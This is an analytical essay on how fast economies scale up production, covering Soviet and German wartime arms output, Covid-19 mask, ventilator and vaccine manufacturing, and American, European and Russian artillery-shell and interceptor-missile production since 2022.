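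Between 1940 and 1942, the number of workers in Soviet arms factories rose by only about half, from 1.8 million to 2.7 million, but their output rose 3.7-fold. Output per worker therefore rose about 2.5-fold. Separate figures for hours exist for engineering and metalworking, where longer hours raised output per worker by about a third and output per hour rose by 82 percent.

### What the Soviet Union gave up

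Defence took 17 percent of Soviet GDP in 1940 and 61 percent in 1942 and 1943, according to *The Soviet Union* (Harrison, 1998). The 61 percent share is far above the 35 to 45 percent that *What It Takes to Mobilize for War* gives as the practical ceiling.

Part of the rise in defence's share of Soviet GDP came from a 34 percent fall in GDP between 1940 and 1942, as Germany occupied the west of the country. Defence spending in 1942 was about 40 percent of 1940 GDP. Kazenkov, Popov and Ermakov (2018), in *That is why Mark Harrison is "right and wrong"*, criticise Harrison's comparisons on these grounds. Their point matters when comparing how well governments mobilised, but Soviet civilians had to live on what was left of the smaller 1942 GDP.

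The measured defence share also depends on the prices used. Soviet statisticians calculated that defence took 57 percent of national output in 1942 at pre-war prices but only 38 percent at current prices. Mass production had made weapons a third cheaper, while food in the open markets cost more than five times as much as in 1940.

Harrison's estimates by sector, in billions of rubles at 1937 prices, show where the resources came from:

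| | 1940 | 1942 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms industry | 10.5 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Civilian industry | 64.5 | 26.1 | 32.6 |
| Agriculture | 69.9 | 27.4 | 45.1 |
| Construction | 10.6 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Transport and communications | 19.3 | 10.2 | 13.7 |

In two years arms rose from 14 to 60 percent of Soviet industrial output, while total industrial output fell by 14 percent. The German occupation caused part of the fall in civilian output, so the government did not choose all of it.

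Soviet consumption per head fell by about 40 percent, and the country stopped replacing worn-out machinery. Bread supplied 80 to 90 percent of the calories in official rations, and only a minority of essential workers received rations large enough to live on. Farms lost their men, horses and tractors to the war, and on one collective farm near Moscow groups of eight or ten women pulled the plough themselves. Harrison thinks at least 2,000 civilians a day died prematurely in 1942, most of them in besieged Leningrad and the labour camps.

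The Soviet government had taken so much from the rest of the economy that arms production was at risk. Tank factories needed steel, fuel, electricity and food for their workers, and the output of all four had plunged. Harrison judges that the war effort of 1942 could have lasted only a few more months. It survived because of the victories at Stalingrad and Kursk and growing Allied aid, most of which came through Lend-Lease, the American programme for supplying allies.

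Allied aid provided about 5 percent of the resources available to the Soviet economy in 1942 and 10 percent in 1943 and 1944. The Red Army made most of its own weapons but came to depend on imported transport, fuel, food and communications equipment, including a million miles of telephone cable. These imports let Soviet factories concentrate on tanks, guns and aircraft. Harrison calculates that the share of Soviet workers directly or indirectly absorbed by defence fell from 52 percent in 1942 to 42 percent in 1943, partly because of the aid. Most of the aid arrived after arms output had jumped, so it did more to sustain mobilisation than to start it.

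### Speer's "armaments miracle"

In the older account, Germany mobilised late by choice. Hitler expected short wars that would need few weapons and little sacrifice from civilians. After the Red Army stopped the Germans outside Moscow in December 1941 and the United States entered the war, he had to prepare for a long one. In February 1942 the armaments minister, Fritz Todt, died in an accident, and Hitler gave the job to his own architect, Albert Speer. Arms output then tripled in two and a half years, despite Allied bombing.

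*Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005) lists the reforms that historians have credited for the "miracle". Speer reduced the number of weapon types and design changes, dropped polishing and other cosmetic work, and made firms share their methods. The government also replaced cost-plus contracts with fixed prices. Cost-plus contracts paid a firm its costs and a percentage on top, so it earned more by spending more, while a fixed price let it keep at least part of what it saved.

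The evidence for the miracle was an index of arms output, which the statistician Rolf Wagenführ later published together with rough estimates of the workforce:

| | Arms output | Workers | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Year 1942 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| New Year 1943 | 177 | 113 | 157 |
| New Year 1944 | 225 | 119 | 189 |
| June–July 1944 | 300 | 130 | 234 |
| November 1944 | 260 | 132 | 197 |

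Speer's officials set arms output in January and February 1942 as 100 in their index. Budraß and his co-authors, following Wagenführ, say the officials deliberately chose two months of low output to make their record look better. If they had chosen a month with output a quarter higher, the index would have peaked at 240. The index left out the growth between 1938 and 1940. It included arms made in occupied countries, while the workforce figures covered only Germany, so output per worker looks higher than it was. It also counted old aircraft that had only been repaired.

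Output per worker in the German munitions industry, which Harrison reproduces from another source, shows how much the starting date matters. The two columns give the same figures with different base years:

| | 1939 = 100 | 1941 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 100 | 132 |
| 1940 | 88 | 115 |
| 1941 | 76 | 100 |
| 1942 | 100 | 131 |
| 1943 | 132 | 173 |
| 1944 | 160 | 211 |

Output per worker more than doubled from 1941 to 1944. But it was no higher in 1942 than in 1939, and by 1944 it was 60 percent above its 1939 level. Much of the gain after 1941 was therefore a recovery from the slump of 1940 and 1941.

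Tank output followed a similar pattern. In the earlier table, German factories made 1.7 times as many tanks in 1941 as in 1940, and output grew by factors of 1.6, 1.7 and 1.7 in the next three years, with no visible change when Speer arrived. The number of aircraft built grew faster each year, by factors of 1.3, 1.4, 1.7 and 1.8, but this was partly because production shifted towards fighters, which are smaller and easier to build than bombers.

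### What the aircraft firms were doing before 1942

Between 1939 and 1941 the number of workers in the German aircraft industry rose by 50 percent, but the number of finished planes rose by only 15 percent. Speer blamed the slump on the incompetence of Hermann Göring, who had run the economy's rearmament plan and the air force. The historian Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), disputes that Germany wasted an easy chance to mobilise in those years. He argues that the country was already straining its resources, and that much of the later output came from factories begun earlier. He adds that if there was a true armaments miracle in 1942, it "occurred, not in Germany, but in the armaments factories of the Urals".

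Budraß and colleagues tested the older account using the annual audits of seven aircraft companies. These companies made up about half of the aircraft industry, which accounted for some 40 percent of German arms output. The air ministry had moved them to fixed prices in 1937, five years before Speer's reform. In 1938 it chose the Junkers Ju 88 bomber for mass production, and Junkers had to share its designs and methods with the other firms that built the plane.

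The labour needed to build one Ju 88 fell from 100,000 hours in October 1939 to 15,317 in August 1941, on average across three firms. Junkers itself needed about 7,000 by 1943. If these figures are comparable, about nine tenths of the reduction came before Speer took office, but output per hour still more than doubled after August 1941.

The companies' accounts show the same pattern of early gains. Value added per worker grew by 17.3 percent a year in 1938 and 1939, 9.2 percent in 1940, 6 percent in 1941, and less than 4 percent a year in 1942 and 1943. The firms' stock of buildings and machinery grew by 18.3 percent a year before 1941 and 8.3 percent a year afterwards.

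The firms kept improving despite high staff turnover. Junkers lost between a fifth and just over a third of its employees every year, and newcomers made up about 40 percent of its workforce. The historians conclude that the firms learned mostly by changing how they organised production, through assembly lines, interchangeable parts and schemes for collecting workers' suggestions.

Switching products set the firms back. A new version of the Ju 88 raised the hours of work per plane for a few months in 1941. Heinkel's factory at Oranienburg had to switch from whole bombers to Ju 88 wings, then to a new bomber and then to fighters, and it was the only one of the seven where output per worker kept falling. In 1943 the air ministry told another firm, Henschel, to prepare to build a heavy fighter, then cancelled the order when the plant was almost ready.

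The audits explain only part of the rise in aircraft output. In the seven firms, the workforce grew by about 10 percent a year after 1941 and value added per worker by about 4 percent, so total value added grew by roughly 14 percent a year. The number of German combat aircraft rose by 66 percent in 1943 alone. Prices fell, so the firms' figures understate real growth, but the firms also became less important as the war went on. Makers of the Ju 88 employed more than half of all airframe workers under the original plan, but only a third by 1943. Most of the fighter factories that drove the final surge were outside the sample.

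In the published journal version, Budrass, Scherner and Streb (2009) confine the claim of continuity to the aircraft industry, which is the best-supported position. Speer probably helped in 1944, when his reforms cut the number of aircraft types in production from 42 to 5, but by then he had been minister for two years.

### Coercion and earlier building

Coercion clearly lets a state take resources from other uses faster. The American government stopped car production 20 months after Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes, and it had to negotiate with the companies for much of that time. Soviet civilian industry shrank by more than half within about a year and a half, partly because of the German invasion, and Stalin faced no organised opposition. Collective farming also let him take grain that peasants might otherwise have kept, which is a large part of why Soviet cities did not starve as Russian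 cities had in the First World War.

Coercion does much less to turn those resources into weapons. Germany was also a dictatorship and relied far more than the Soviet Union on forced labour in its arms plants, yet its output peaked later. Foreign workers and prisoners of war in German war production rose from half a million in 1941 to 3.5 million in 1944, a third of the munitions workforce. Of the 853,000 workers whom the Soviet government mobilised into the arms industry in 1942, only 68,000 were prisoners, although all of them worked under harsh discipline. The United States used the least force and increased its output fastest, partly because it started from a low level and its factories were far from the fighting.

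Forced workers also had little reason to work well. The German aircraft firm Arado dismissed 1,100 workers for lack of aptitude in 1942. Budraß and his co-authors suspect that many Germans whom the state had moved into arms work failed on purpose so they could go home. At Heinkel's Oranienburg factory, concentration camp prisoners made up 53 percent of the workforce by March 1944. Output per worker fell there, but the factory changed products repeatedly, so it is impossible to say how much the use of prisoners contributed.

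Earlier investment and training explain more of the speed in both countries. The 1942 jump in Soviet output relied on existing machines and on methods that factories had learned in the 1930s. Between 1937 and 1939, Germany put 60 percent of its industrial investment into producing iron ore, synthetic oil and synthetic rubber at home, while its aircraft firms expanded and trained workers. If a German aircraft plant took 31 months to reach full operation, as the average American one did, a plant begun in July 1939 would have reached it in February 1942, the month Speer became minister.

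## Masks, ventilators and vaccines in the Covid-19 pandemic

Most countries in the Second World War needed years to multiply their arms output, even when their governments could compel almost any firm or worker. During the Covid-19 pandemic, factories changed what they made much faster and mostly without compulsion. Chinese firms raised mask output nearly sixfold in early 2020, and two American car makers delivered 80,000 ventilators by the end of August. By the end of 2021, vaccine makers had produced about 11 billion doses of vaccines that had not existed two years earlier.

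### Masks

An ordinary medical mask consists of layers of non-woven plastic fabric, two ear loops and a metal nose strip. China made about half of the world's masks before the pandemic, or 20 million a day according to China Services Info's *China's daily mask output exceeds 110m units*. ChinaFile's *Why Can’t You Buy a Mask?* gives only about 10 million a day for 2019. The higher figure fits better with Xinhua's *Mask production in China resumes 60% capacity* (2020), which reported that factories were making just over 10 million a day in early February 2020, just after the Lunar New Year holiday, with 60 percent of capacity back at work. That implies a full capacity of about 17 million a day. Demand was far higher, and China imported 730 million masks between 24 January and 11 February, about 38 million a day.

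Chinese factories made 116 million masks on 29 February, 12 times as many as on 1 February, when output was low because many factories were still shut, according to Xinhua's *China's daily mask output exceeds 110 million units* (2020). That was nearly six times the normal 20 million. Capacity rose from 20 million to 110 million a day within the month, doubling about every 12 days. These totals include non-medical masks. On 25 February, medical masks made up only a little over 30 million of the 76 million produced, according to Xinhua's *China's daily mask output exceeds 70 million units* (2020).

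In *China boosts face mask production capacity by 450 per cent*, Ren counted 3,000 new entrants, including the car makers BYD and SAIC, the iPhone assembler Foxconn and the oil company Sinopec. Some already had suitable machines. A nappy maker in Guangdong converted one line to make 1,000 masks a minute, or 1.4 million a day if it ran nonstop. Nappy and mask machines both unroll thin plastic fabric, cut it and seal the layers together. Car makers had no similar machines, but mask machines are small and fairly simple, and BYD built its own.

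The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, identified the fabric in a mask's filter layer as the main input bottleneck. This fabric consists of very fine plastic fibres, made by a process called melt-blowing, and has an electric charge that helps it catch particles. Gereffi (2020) notes that only a limited number of companies in the world made it. The raw plastic, polypropylene, was abundant. According to Argus' *PP still weak despite increased Chinese mask output*, the grade used for non-woven fabric made up only 7 percent of Chinese polypropylene production, and Sinopec was cutting its polypropylene output because other customers had stopped buying. China soon had plenty of mask machines too, but the supply of good masks depended on the few plants that made the filter fabric. This may be why so much of the early growth was in non-medical masks, which can use a poorer filter or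 none.

American hospitals had relied on cheap imports, so the United States had few mask plants to expand. In April 2020 the Trump administration made the American company 3M ship 167 million N95 masks, which filter out at least 95 percent of small particles, from its factories in China. *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022) cites the episode as evidence that the government's powers could extend to American firms' plants abroad.

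American mask makers had good reason not to expand. Prestige Ameritech, a Texas firm, expanded during the 2009 swine-flu pandemic and nearly went bankrupt when hospitals returned to imports. In January 2020 its co-owner, Mike Bowen, told federal officials that the firm could restart its idle N95 lines. They did not accept the offer, and he did not want to hire workers without long-term orders. Dozens of other American firms began making masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. In May 2021 federal health officials told vaccinated people they could stop wearing masks in most places. Imports were again cheaper than American masks, and many of the new producers laid off workers or closed within months.

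### Ventilators

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who can't breathe unaided. It has hundreds of parts, and a fault can kill, so a car company could not design a safe one in a few weeks. General Motors and Ford instead built ventilators that other companies had designed.

General Motors built ventilators with Ventec Life Systems, a small manufacturer near Seattle. The two companies first spoke on 17 and 18 March 2020, and hospitals in the Chicago area received the first machines in April (General Motors, 2020). IndyCar's *GM Shifts to Production of Vital Medical Supplies with Ingenuity, Innovation* (2020) reports that General Motors used its supplier network to find the parts in just over a week. On 8 April the government announced a contract for 30,000 machines under the Defense Production Act, though General Motors had already said it would build ventilators whether or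 not it had to (Michigan Public, 2020). General Motors delivered the last machine on 31 August. It gives the time taken as 154 days, which means it started counting on 30 March, before the government announced the contract.

Ford worked with GE Healthcare, which had licensed a simple ventilator from Airon, a small company in Florida. HealthDay's *GM, Ford finish making 80,000 ventilators* (2020) wrongly credits Ventec with the designs of both Ford's and General Motors' ventilators. Ford aimed to start production at a parts plant near Ypsilanti in the week of 20 April and to make 50,000 machines by early July. It finished nearly two months late, at about the same time as General Motors.

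| | General Motors and Ventec | Ford and GE Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Contract value | $489.4 million | $336 million |
| Cost per machine | $16,300 | $6,700 |
| Completed | 31 August 2020 | about the end of August 2020 |

The Airon machine was cheaper partly because it did less. It ran on compressed gas without electricity, and some doctors doubted that it suited the sickest Covid patients.

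Both companies moved far faster than Ford had at Willow Run, where it first had to redraw the plans for the whole bomber. In 2020 the car makers received finished designs that regulators already knew, and most of the work was assembling bought-in parts, which needs few special machine tools. Their factories had also closed in March because of the virus, so workers, engineers and suppliers were idle.

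Even so, the ventilators came too late for the emergency that prompted them. The number of Covid patients in American hospitals first peaked in mid-April 2020, at about 60,000. General Motors planned to ship a little over 600 machines that month and Ford about 1,500, together less than 3 percent of the combined order. Doctors also learned to treat many patients with oxygen and other less invasive methods, so hospitals needed fewer ventilators than officials had feared. In January 2021 hospitals had more than twice as many Covid patients, but by then the government had a large reserve of machines, and the shortage of nurses trained to run them was a more serious limit.

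Ford's plant went back to making car parts. General Motors handed its factory in Kokomo, Indiana, to Ventec, whose monthly output had grown eightyfold.

### Paying for vaccines before the trials ended

Vaccine makers usually wait for the results of Phase 3 trials before investing in large plants, because most candidates fail. In these trials, which follow tests on small groups, tens of thousands of people receive either the vaccine or a comparison product, often a placebo. Before Covid-19, no new vaccine had completed its clinical trials in less than four years.

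In the spring of 2020 the American government started Operation Warp Speed, which paid companies to set up production while the trials were still running. If a vaccine failed, the government would lose the money. Bown and Bollyky (2021), in *How COVID-19 vaccine supply chains emerged in the midst of a pandemic*, date the first sizeable purchase commitments to July 2020, four months before any company had Phase 3 results.

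Moderna's case shows how much time this saved. The company had never sold a product and had only a small plant when it signed a ten-year agreement with Lonza, a Swiss contract manufacturer, on 1 May 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, and by the end of February 2021 American plants had supplied 55 million doses. If Moderna had waited for authorisation to sign with Lonza, and the rest of the schedule had shifted with it, those doses would have arrived 33 weeks later, in mid-October 2021.

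In 2020 the American government signed contracts worth $18 billion for six vaccine candidates, which used three different technologies. If each had a 40 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all six would fail would be 0.6⁶, or about 5 percent, compared with 60 percent for a single candidate. In reality the chances were linked, because two vaccines of the same type can fail for the same reason, so the variety of technologies mattered as well as the number of candidates. By the end of 2021 American regulators had authorised three of the six, from Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson. Bown and Bollyky estimate that the United States spent more than $3 billion on candidates that regulators had not approved by July 2021, which is small next to economic losses in the trillions. One model that Bown cites suggests that the government should have spent more than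 three times the $18 billion, on 27 candidates.

The contracts divided the risk in different ways. Moderna received public money for its trials and manufacturing, which economists call "push" funding. It also received "pull" funding, or payment for finished doses. The government agreed to pay $12.25 for each of the first 100 million doses, plus $3 if regulators authorised the vaccine by 31 January 2021. Pfizer took only pull funding. It agreed to supply 100 million doses at $19.50 each, and the government would pay nothing until regulators had authorised the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered it. Pfizer could afford this risk as one of the world's largest drug companies, so its case does not show that smaller firms could have done without money in advance.

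Other buyers also paid early. Britain signed contracts worth £2.9 billion for 267 million doses and paid £914 million of this up front, much of it non-refundable. Germany put nearly €1 billion into BioNTech, the inventor of Pfizer's vaccine, and CureVac, another German firm. The European Union lent these two firms €175 million in the summer of 2020 and signed most of its purchase agreements that autumn. India, home to the world's largest vaccine manufacturer by volume, did not subsidise its producers until April 2021.

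### Teaching the process to other companies' plants

Nearly 100 plants helped to make the six vaccines that Bown and Bollyky traced, and many belonged to contract manufacturers, which make medicines for other companies. Another firm may be able to copy a simple drug from its chemical formula, but vaccine makers also have to hand over the production process, because small changes in how they grow, filter or mix the material can change the product. The developer's engineers had to move the process from small laboratory batches to large production lines, train the new plant's staff, and show regulators that different crews could make the same vaccine every time.

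Pfizer had the easiest start because it used its own American factories. It made room in them by moving production of some other medicines to contractors, at a cost of $150 million. A plant in Missouri made the DNA template, and one in Massachusetts used it to make messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions to cells. A third plant, in Michigan, mixed the messenger RNA with fats and filled the vials.

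AstraZeneca relied almost entirely on other companies' plants, more than 20 of them around the world. To make it easier to transfer production, it had every plant use the same equipment and the same 50 or so disposable items. An executive at Pall, which supplied much of this equipment, said that separate versions for each site would have required over 1,000 different parts. But standard equipment also meant that all the plants depended on the same few suppliers. Low yields at a Belgian plant still left the company far short of its promised deliveries to the European Union in early 2021.

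The worst failure was at Emergent BioSolutions in Baltimore. The government had paid the company since 2012 to keep capacity in reserve for a pandemic, and in 2020 it assigned the plant both the AstraZeneca and the Johnson & Johnson vaccines. Staff let one contaminate the other. Production stopped for four months in 2021, and Emergent had to destroy about 300 million doses' worth of vaccine that was contaminated or had expired. Keeping a plant in reserve saves the time needed to build it, but Emergent's had never made vaccines on such a scale, and its quality controls were inadequate.

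Conversion could be slow even when the product was proven. In March 2021 the government arranged for Merck, whose own Covid vaccines had failed, to make the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Merck took seven months to start filling vials in Pennsylvania. Its North Carolina plant, which had to make the vaccine's active ingredient, produced nothing that year.

### The inputs that ran short

Vaccine makers ran short of filters, filtration pumps and the sterile plastic bags that line the tanks in which they grow cells. Pfizer and Moderna needed the special fats that form lipid nanoparticles, which protect the messenger RNA, in volumes no one had ever bought before. ABEC, which makes tank bags, said in May 2021 that its normal delivery time was 16 to 18 weeks, but that customers were reporting waits of 10 to 12 months. Skilled workers were scarce too, and Moderna's chief executive called people "the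 bottleneck" in its European expansion.

The American government had tried to prevent such shortages, but it spent most of the money on the easier items. From June to December 2020 it awarded about $464 million to expand production of glass vials, syringes and needles. It awarded $31 million to Cytiva, the main American supplier of bags, tanks and cell-growing materials. Officials could see that every vaccine would need vials, but in 2020 they did not know which specialised inputs each company would require, and they had little information about Pfizer's supply chain.

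Bown suggests that the government's priority ratings may have made the shortages worse. Suppliers could not charge more for rated orders and expected demand to collapse when the pandemic ended, so they had less reason to expand. But the ratings did move scarce supplies to vaccine plants. In Indiana, the contract manufacturer Catalent had to stop work on a drug for thyroid eye disease to bottle vaccines.

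Plants produced more as they gained experience. In February 2021 Pfizer said it expected to cut the time needed to make a batch from 110 days to 60. Supply also rose by 20 percent at once, with no change in the factory, when European regulators agreed in January 2021 that staff could draw six doses from a Pfizer vial instead of five.

### How many doses

*COVID-19 vaccine production, to December 31st 2021*, from the Global Commission for Post-Pandemic Policy, puts world output by the end of 2021 at more than 10.9 billion doses, and *11 billion COVID-19 vaccines produced in 2021*, from the drug-industry association IFPMA, puts it at 11.2 billion. Giving everyone in the world two doses would have taken roughly 14 billion. Factories made over 1.5 billion in December 2021 alone, and at that rate the remaining 3 billion would have taken about two months. But rich countries received far more than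 their share, and many were already giving third doses.

American plants led at first, making 103 million vaccine doses by the end of February 2021. European plants overtook them in total output in May, and Indian plants did so in June. By the end of the year, Europe had made over 2.5 billion doses, India 1.6 billion and the United States about 1 billion. Early American funding therefore produced early doses but not the largest output. The contracts covered enough doses for the American population, and neither Pfizer nor Moderna had much reason to build plants in 2021 that might stand idle a year later. The American government had also insisted that doses made under its contracts stay in the country, which pushed companies to build separate supply chains in Europe for everyone else.

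### Why peacetime economies could do this

Masks, ventilators and vaccines differed in how closely they resembled what factories already made, how many specialised inputs they needed, and how sure producers were of selling them.

| | Masks | Ventilators | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest existing work | Nappies and other non-woven goods | Existing ventilators, assembly of car electronics | Other vaccines and biological drugs |
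| Specialised inputs | Mainly filter fabric | Hundreds of parts, found through car suppliers | Dozens, from a few suppliers |
| Demand at the start | Urgent, with no promise that it would last | Fixed government orders | Dependent on trials, so governments promised to buy |
| Time to large output | About a month | Three to five months | About ten months |

Masks were quicker than vaccines on all three counts, so the table can't show which one mattered most. Comparisons between vaccine plants give a better indication. Merck's North Carolina plant had a proven product and a certain buyer, but it still needed more than nine months of refitting. Moderna's two main production sites used the same process and the same contractor, Lonza. The New Hampshire site, which had American government funding, was producing on a large scale in 2020, while the new lines in Switzerland, apparently without such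 funding, had not started by early January 2021. The Swiss lines were larger, which may explain some of their delay. Advance payment brought production forward when the contractor knew what to build, but it could not remove the time needed to refit a plant for an unfamiliar process.

Governments also asked for only a very small share of economic output. The $18 billion that Operation Warp Speed committed in 2020 was less than a tenth of 1 percent of American GDP, and the two ventilator contracts together came to about 0.004 percent. If China had made 110 million masks a day for a year, at the 4 cents each that Gereffi gives for surgical masks, the total would have been about $1.6 billion, or roughly 0.01 percent of its GDP. Even if every vaccine dose made by the end of 2021 had cost the $19.50 that Pfizer charged the American government, the total would have been about 0.2 percent of a year's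 world output. At its wartime peak, American aircraft production alone cost as much as a tenth of pre-war GDP.

At this scale, governments could get what they wanted without stopping much other production. Ford and General Motors did not have to worry about losing customers to rivals, because all the car plants were shut, and the extra demand on steel mills and power stations was very small. The shortages were in narrow markets such as filter fabric and tank bags, where a few firms supplied the whole world and demand had multiplied within months. A much larger programme would also have run into general shortages like those of 1942.

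### Idle capacity afterwards

CureVac built a supply chain for up to a billion doses a year, using plants in several European countries. In June 2021 its vaccine had disappointing Phase 3 trial results. According to Bown, no one converted the network to make another company's vaccine, and the capacity went to waste. Some waste is unavoidable when funders pay for capacity before a vaccine is proven, but advance agreements about which vaccine a plant would switch to might have saved part of CureVac's capacity.

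Some governments withdrew funding as the 2009 flu pandemic subsided, and vaccine makers lost money they had invested. Bown and Bollyky suggest that this made some of these companies less willing to take risks in 2020. In the Covid-19 pandemic, by contrast, the American government appears to have honoured its contracts with AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, although American regulators had not authorised any of their vaccines by the end of 2021. Vaccine makers therefore have more reason than American mask makers to trust a government's promise to buy in the next pandemic.

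## Shells, missiles and drones since 2022

In 2020, Chinese factories multiplied their mask output in about a month. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States took four years to raise output of its standard artillery shell from 14,000 a month to 36,000. In roughly the same time, Ukrainian workshops went from making a few thousand small drones a year to making millions. The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, then depleted American stocks of interceptor missiles that take more than three years to replace.

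### Shell output in America, Europe and Russia

In 2023 Ukraine fired about 6,000 artillery shells a day. Before the invasion, American plants made 14,000 shells a month of the NATO standard size, 155 mm in diameter, according to Stars and Stripes (2026), which is fewer than Ukraine fired in three days. The US Army set a goal of 100,000 a month by October 2025, but production had reached only 36,000 by March 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). An Army official gave the same figure in July, according to Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu*. Since the invasion, output has grown at a pace that doubles it about every three years.

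European plants could make between 230,000 and 300,000 shells a year when the war began. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within twelve months. It had delivered about half by the deadline and needed most of 2024 to deliver the rest. The European Commission then aimed for a capacity of 2 million shells a year by the end of 2025, and its defence commissioner said that year that Europe was on course to reach it.

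The European goal is for capacity, which is what plants could make with enough orders, workers and explosives, and actual output can be much lower. In July 2024 journalists at Radio Free Europe and several partner outlets concluded that real capacity was about a third of what EU officials claimed. Europe has probably expanded faster than the United States, but its lead may be much smaller than the official figures suggest.

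Estimates for Russia vary even more. NATO officials said in early 2024 that Russia was making about 250,000 artillery rounds a month, or 3 million a year. That February, Watling and Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported that Russian industry expected to make 1.3 million 152 mm shells and 800,000 122 mm shells in 2024. The total of 2.1 million is 30 percent below the NATO figure. Estonia's foreign intelligence service later put Russian output at about 7 million in 2025, up from 400,000 in 2021, but its count also includes mortar bombs, tank rounds and rockets.

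The estimates also differ in whether they include old shells that Russian plants refurbished from storage. Refurbishing a shell takes far less work than making one, and the supply of old shells eventually runs out. Russia has also received millions of shells from North Korea. But even the lowest estimate for 2024 is nearly five times what American plants made each month in 2026.

### Forging, explosives and propellant

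To make a shell, a plant heats a steel billet, forges it into a hollow body and machines it to size. A second plant fills the body with explosive and packs it. Other factories make the fuze, which sets off the explosive, and the propellant charge, which drives the shell out of the gun.

In July 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, named the forged bodies as the factor that kept the Army from its goal. Breaking Defense gives the figures for each plant:

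| Plant | Planned bodies a month | Made in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

The plants made about 10,000 more shell bodies than there were finished rounds that month, so a later step may also have been slow, or some of the bodies may have gone to other customers. But the Army needs more forging to reach 100,000.

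The Army paid $469 million for the Mesquite plant, which opened in May 2024 and by March 2026 had not made one usable shell body. To save time, the contractor, General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, bought machines that were immediately available but designed for the M107, a shell from 1958. It tried to adapt them to the newer M795, which has a longer body and uses a different steel. Nobody had shown that the machines could meet American specifications. Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026) adds that the Army awarded the contract without inviting competitors, and that some Army officials regretted this.

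The contractor, General Dynamics, missed its first milestones within seven months, and in August 2025 the Army ordered work to stop. Under a settlement announced in July 2026, the company will finish the plant with its own money, with a capacity of 20,000 shell bodies a month instead of 30,000. The Army expects other suppliers to provide another 9,000 a month by December 2028, more than three years after the original deadline. General Dynamics also runs the Scranton plant, which is far behind its goal because of trouble with equipment upgrades, but its Wilkes-Barre plant is meeting its goal, so the company's management can't be the whole explanation for the delays.

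Meanwhile the Army has expanded the filling plants faster than the forges. In April 2026 it opened a $36 million plant in Kansas that can fill 12,000 shells a month (Chambers 2026, *The U.S. Army and Day & Zimmermann inaugurate new artillery load, assemble*). A much larger complex in Iowa will cost $635 million (Chambers 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*). The Army hopes to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but if the older forges all reach their targets and Mesquite still makes nothing, there will be enough shell bodies for only 71,000.

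Explosives could become the next bottleneck. An M795 shell holds about 11 kilograms of TNT, so making 100,000 shells a month would take roughly 13,000 tonnes a year. The United States closed its last TNT plant in 1986 and has since relied on foreign suppliers, mainly Nitro-Chem in Poland. Nitro-Chem makes about 10,000 tonnes a year and also supplies European armies. In November 2024 the Army ordered a new TNT plant in Kentucky for $435 million, to be ready in 2028. American plants can also fill the M795 with another explosive, IMX-101, which eases the shortage but also depends on specialised chemical plants.

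Propellant is made from nitrocellulose, which chemical plants usually produce by treating short cotton fibres with acid. The head of Rheinmetall, Germany's largest ammunition maker, said in 2024 that Europe bought more than 70 percent of these fibres from China. France stopped making propellant for large guns at its Bergerac plant in 2007 and restarted only in 2025.

Gun barrels also wear out, and the US Army makes large barrels for howitzers and tanks only at Watervliet Arsenal in New York. In 2024, Ukraine's use of one type of howitzer created demand for more than 30 barrels a month, which the arsenal could not meet. In October 2026 the Army was still looking for companies that could make up to 10 a month within three years, according to Military Times' *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* (2026).

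### Interceptor missiles and the "wartime footing"

In November 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth said he was moving the Pentagon and the arms industry to a "wartime footing". *Putting the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, takes this to mean being ready to fight or deter a war. The government pursues that readiness through long contracts, subsidies and investment. In a wartime economy, by contrast, the state directs production and labour and puts consumers second.

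American defence spending was 3.1 percent of GDP in 2025. President Trump's budget request for 2027 would raise it to an estimated 4.6 percent, about a tenth of the share in the Second World War. So far, any rapid growth in missile output has had to come from within a small industry, with little help from the rest of the economy.

The war with Iran showed how small the missile industry was. Before the war, the United States had about 2,330 Patriot interceptors, which shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Five months after it began, only 759 to 827 were left, according to CSIS estimates in Military Times' *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons* (2026). Stocks of THAAD, which intercepts missiles at higher altitudes, fell from 452 to between 234 and 278. CSIS estimated that the newest Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE, takes about 42 months to produce, and a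 THAAD about 53. A PAC-3 MSE ordered in August 2026 would therefore arrive in early 2030.

Since January 2026 the Pentagon has signed agreements with the missile makers and, unusually, directly with their suppliers. The planned increases in annual capacity are large:

| Missile | Capacity before | Goal | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE | about 600 | 2,000 | 3.3-fold |
| THAAD | 96 | 400 | 4.2-fold |
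| SM-6 naval interceptor | about 125 | over 500 | 4-fold |
| Tomahawk cruise missile | about 60 | over 1,000 | 17-fold |

The Pentagon wants the PAC-3 increase by 2030, which requires output to grow by about 35 percent a year. Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* lists seven-year contracts worth $58.6 billion for PAC-3 and $35.3 billion for THAAD, along with $22.9 billion for Tomahawks. It also cites analysts who say the Pentagon receives about 20 Patriots and 15 Tomahawks a month and expects no THAADs in 2026. Fifteen Tomahawks a month is 180 a year, so the starting figure of 60 may be too low. Foreign customers presumably take many of the Patriots that the Pentagon does not receive.

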